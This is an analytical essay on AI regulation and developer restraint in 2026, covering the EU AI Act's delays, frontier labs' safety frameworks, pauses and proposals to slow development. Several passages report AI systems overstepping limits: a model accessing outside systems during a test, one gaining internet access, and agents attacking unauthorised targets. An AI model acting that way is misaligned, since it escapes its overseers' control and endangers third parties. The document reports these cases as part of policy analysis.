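| Eight original prohibitions | February 2025 | Unchanged |
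| Prohibitions on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None planned | December 2026 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-made content, for generators already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

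The EU kept all its existing prohibitions and added two, one on realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person who has not consented and one on child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such images. It also breaks the law if users can predictably get them from its ordinary image generator and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The regulation prohibits these uses but explicitly allows companies to develop the underlying ability to make images.

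Some of the duties were reduced as well as delayed. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently. AI in machinery will mostly come under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028.

The delay could also have lasting effects. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A program for sorting job applications first sold in November 2027 might therefore avoid the checks for years. Companies update AI products often, which should limit the problem. The original Act also set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

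The same law gave the EU's central regulator, the Commission's AI Office, a wider enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. The office now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Repair or retreat?

Those who call the delay a repair can point to the missing standards. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following official technical standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, after the original duties would have begun. Several countries had also been slow to set up enforcement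 authorities. On this view, the old date would have forced companies to spend money on compliance without knowing what regulators would accept.

The official explanations mostly follow this reasoning. The Council, which represents national governments, said the delay would provide legal certainty and more consistent enforcement, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The regulation justifies the new dates by citing late standards, late authorities and rising costs. The word "competitiveness" appears instead in a separate passage about companies that have to follow two sets of product rules at once.

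But competitiveness mattered more in the politics than in the legal text. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be none. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the package. The affected companies welcomed it, including banks, which already use a lot of AI (Luke Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

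Critics call the delay a retreat out of concern for the people these systems judge. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the wider package, which also covered data protection, as a historic rollback of digital rights. A better standard in 2028 does not help a job applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2027. Standards are only one way to comply, so the duties could have applied without them. Companies also help write the standards, and they have little reason to hurry if the law is postponed whenever the standards are late.

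Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and gave Europe more time without fixing anything.

The repair explanation is convincing for the first delay, because the standards were missing, but less convincing for the lighter training duty, which had nothing to do with standards. Still, Parliament and the national governments resisted some of the Commission's plans. The Commission's draft contained no new prohibitions and would have ended companies' training duty. If lawmakers had only wanted to help European companies compete, they would probably have accepted more of it. If the standards are ready in 2027 and Europe postpones the duties again, the repair explanation will be much harder to defend.

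### Refusals compared with duties to assess

In Europe, outright refusals have clearly lasted better than duties to assess. All eight prohibitions survived a revision that postponed the high-risk duties before most of them had applied. The American evidence is mixed. San Francisco is the neatest comparison because it adopted a ban and an approval requirement in the same ordinance, so politicians and crime were the same for both. Five years later, its voters weakened the requirement and left the ban alone. But New Orleans loosened its ban after 19 months, while San Diego's duty to review its cameras lasted and eventually led to a refusal.

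Whether each limit held may have depended less on its legal form than on how much people stood to lose by obeying it. Few European companies depended on social scoring, and obeying a prohibition requires no technical standards. The high-risk duties, however, would have cost thousands of companies money. New Orleans had denied its police something they wanted while murders were rising. If so, a prohibition on a profitable or popular use of AI would be no more likely to hold than a duty to assess that use.

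Researchers could check this by following all 22 places that had approval laws in January 2022 and every city that had banned face recognition by then. They would record each amendment and repeal, and how much each limit burdened the people it bound. They would also need police records of searches by other agencies and of alerts from private cameras, because a ban can remain in law while officers routinely avoid it. Where assessments are required, they should count the systems that a department or company rejected, changed or abandoned after an assessment. Europe's new prohibition on sexual images will be a useful addition, since apps that make them already have customers.

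## Do AI developers' own limits hold against rivals?

Few European companies lost anything when the EU banned social scoring, but the companies that build the most capable AI models would lose a great deal by holding one back, because each has rivals a few months behind. They have nevertheless written their own rules for when they will hold a model back.

### From test to safeguard

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main rules, the Preparedness Framework, the company tests major new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, improve AI itself, and help make biological or chemical weapons. Staff compare the results with two thresholds. A model rated "High" could make known kinds of severe harm easier to cause, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could cause harm in ways that were not possible before. It needs safeguards during development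 too, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before release. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

OpenAI's models reached "Critical", its highest threshold for cyberattacks, in the summer of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company still released GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on accounts it considers risky.

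A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. It explains that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can rewrite those additional parts at any time.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work similarly. They define "critical capability levels" and use early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. The company then plans safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, and its own review bodies judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

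Anthropic used to have the firmest rule. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause development if it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is organised differently, with recommendations for the whole industry first, then a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with some outside review. One appendix contains notes on the old safety levels, and another covers commitments related to competitors.

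All three companies write their own standards, judge whether their own models meet them, and can change the standards afterwards. A drug company would have the same freedom if it chaired the NICE committee considering its medicine. The frameworks still have some value because staff and customers can complain when a company ignores a published rule, but the main thing that holds a company to its framework is the embarrassment of changing it.

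### The clauses about rivals

In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its framework the same year, Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

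In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argues in the policy document that if responsible developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes this passage and reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Some of the people behind the change also thought the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

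According to Time, Anthropic promises in its new policy to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders think both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Many outsiders considered this a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a Wall Street Journal headline saying that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments. He thinks blaming competition for the change is oversimplified but not wrong. He reports that some people now regard every laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. Others ask why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

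Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable. If a rival is about to sell a model that helps people make weapons, the public gains little from one company's refusal to sell a similar one. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. An unconditional commitment is useful mainly because it binds a company even when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached. As far as is publicly known, the commitment had never stopped Anthropic from developing or releasing a model.

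When each company would rather hold back as long as the others do, the conditional clauses are sensible promises, and more believable than promises to hold back whatever rivals do. But they require every company to be able to see whether the others are complying. OpenAI's clause also covers only how its requirements might be lowered. It would be more useful as an offer to rivals if it listed the additional limits OpenAI would accept once its rivals did too.

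### Restraint in 2026

Developers did hold models back during 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic gave up revenue from other customers by doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests within months, and by late July Anthropic's customers were already using that model's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The limited release gained a few months for repairs, but it could not have kept the capability scarce for much longer.

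OpenAI's two pauses followed accidents. In August an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and began rewriting its safety rules. The pause was to last about two weeks. The second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November account, "Managing frontier AI risk". The company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

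These pauses do not seem to have hurt OpenAI's position much, since by December its GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. They show that a company will stop for a week or two to fix a containment problem that it also wants fixed for its own reasons. They are weaker evidence of whether it would give up a profitable model that worked as intended.

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because the company says no incident caused it. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its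 classifiers, which detect misuse, improve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

The pause took dozens of technical staff off building models and put them on safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic's shares still rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That is weak evidence that restraint pays, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and there were rumours that weekend that it had made a breakthrough against encryption.

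| Restraint | Prompted by | How long | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at cyberattacks | A few months from April | Sales to other customers |
| OpenAI's August pause | A model accessed outside systems | About two weeks | A later start for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model gained internet access | 11 days | Lost work on its most capable models |
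| Anthropic's training delay | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks, to January | Part of its lead |
| Anthropic's release pause | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Still in force in early December | Postponed launches |

None of these limits has lasted a year yet, and none of the companies kept refusing for long after a rival began to sell what it had refused. The European bans on growing modified corn have lasted 11 years despite such competition. AI developers have shown that they can delay a model, which is valuable, but there is little evidence yet that they can refuse one.

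*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also encourage restraint, because companies compete for researchers and many researchers care about safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, which gives some independent reason to think that staff matter.

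Amodei's theory works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as admitting outside evaluators. Rivals seem less likely to copy a company's decision not to sell a model, because they could immediately gain the customers it turned away. Some safety researchers have also concluded that Anthropic speeds up the race by being at the front. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

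### How much time one refusal can buy

One company's refusal protects the public only until somebody else supplies the capability. That protection ends, at the latest, when someone releases a comparable open-weight model.

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Anthropic's six-week delay is about half of Raschka's three-month estimate, and OpenAI's 11-day pause is about an eighth of it.

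Both figures start from models the public can already use, so the true limit may be somewhat longer for a company that keeps its best model private. Withholding a model also stops rivals from training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Simon Willison notes that Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. If open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, they would take longer to match a model they could not query.

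Three to seven months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but too short for most of the ways a society might decide whether it wants a capability. A full study by the Office of Technology Assessment would have come too late. A citizens' panel that met quickly might report in time, but parliament would then have to act on its report within weeks.

### Binding all the rivals at once

If no company can hold out alone, the obvious alternative is a rule that binds them all. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical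 and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. That is probably why people who disagree about when to slow down could all sign it.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments then to seek an understanding with China. He said some useful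 cooperation was legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to delay models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. The most specific proposal is that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of this delay, during which it can still use the new model for safety work.

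Some arithmetic shows how much the wait could matter. If a company produces a new generation of models every *g* months and each generation must wait *w* months before helping with the next, progress falls to at most

*g* / (*g* + *w*)

of its former speed if the whole wait is lost time. With a new generation every six months, a 60-day wait would slow progress by about 25 percent and a 90-day wait by about 33 percent. Anthropic's 14 days would slow it by about 7 percent. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. At that rate it would take at least three years of 90-day waits to gain the extra year that Amodei wants.

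The same calculation shows why he wants a law. Over two years, a company that waited 90 days each time would complete fewer than three generations, while a rival that never waited would complete four. Few boards would accept that voluntarily. Anthropic's version causes at most a fifth as much delay, which is probably why the company could adopt it alone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb more easily than the many firms that make small custom models for business customers.

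If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The objection would be decisive against a law that covered every company. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), so most of the small firms Sacks describes would be exempt. The objection still has some force for startups trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would bear the cost.

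The exemption creates a different problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. Covering these models would hurt the firms Sacks wants to protect, but exempting them might make the law ineffective as soon as an open-weight model caught up with the models it covers. A threshold based on what a model can do would work better than one based on its maker's size, since it would exempt a small firm's invoice-reading program but not its model for breaking into networks.

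In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading developer set the pace. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a limit on the rate of progress tends to preserve the existing ranking. Congress therefore has good reason to write the rules itself rather than treat Amodei's outline as a draft bill. But the objection doesn't show that his proposed rules are bad, and Anthropic's own delay gave up some of the lead that a self-interested plan would protect.

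Sacks has also replied that the laboratories are free to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, instead of an approval system. Anthropic's decision in November proved him partly right, because the company slowed down without a law, but only by six weeks, and Amodei thinks a year or two is needed. Liability would give companies another reason to be careful, though it works badly for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

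### What Washington has done

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies joined and that the agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an agreement may spread the cheaper practices, but it does nothing to stop a company from abandoning a limit that becomes expensive.

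Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But OpenAI's leaders published a memo on the same day as his second essay, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh's sequel, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), treats this as an opening for legislation.

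The US government has shown that it can restrain two rivals by the same standard. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and divide access into restricted tiers. OpenAI therefore could not simply take the customers Anthropic had lost, and preventing that is the main purpose of a joint limit. However, the restrictions lasted only weeks and applied only to companies under American control.

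### China

Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they waited 90 days in each generation and Chinese developers never waited, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. With 60-day waits, the lead would last three to six generations.

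This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would advance just as fast without newer American models to learn from. Amodei would also tighten controls on exports to China during the wait, to slow its developers. But chip controls make cooperation harder. A government that suspects the United States of using a joint slowdown to keep its lead has little reason to join one, and keeping that lead is an explicit aim of Amodei's plan.

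The American and Chinese governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. A hotline helps when both sides want to prevent the same accident, but neither could use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a stronger model. It therefore doesn't provide the assurance that Landemore and Tang want. Evaluators inside American companies could eventually give China that assurance, if China trusted them. For the United States to have the same assurance, China would have to admit someone to its own companies.

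### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic's release pause could become the first good test of a developer's own limit. The company could publish the standard its misuse classifiers must meet before it ends the pause, and let its outside evaluators decide whether the classifiers meet it. If Anthropic kept waiting after a rival sold a clearly stronger model, Sacks would have good grounds for saying that companies can restrain themselves. The case for a law would be much stronger if Anthropic lowered the standard within weeks of the rival's launch.

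To test the waiting period, evaluators at every frontier company could record when each model finished training and when staff first used it to improve the next. Comparing progress before and after a common wait took effect would show whether it slowed development or whether researchers did the same work with the older model. A 14-day wait is probably too short to show up in such data, so Congress or the companies would have to try a longer one.

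Raschka's and Epoch AI's measurements of how far open-weight models lag could help show whether Chinese developers depend on American progress. If American companies slowed down together and open-weight models stayed three months behind, Chinese developers would be slowing down too, which would suggest that they do. If the gap closed by roughly a month for every month of American delay, Chinese developers would be advancing independently, and a slowdown without China would only give China the lead. Tighter chip controls introduced at the same time would make the result harder to interpret, so it would help to know beforehand how much computing power Chinese developers had.
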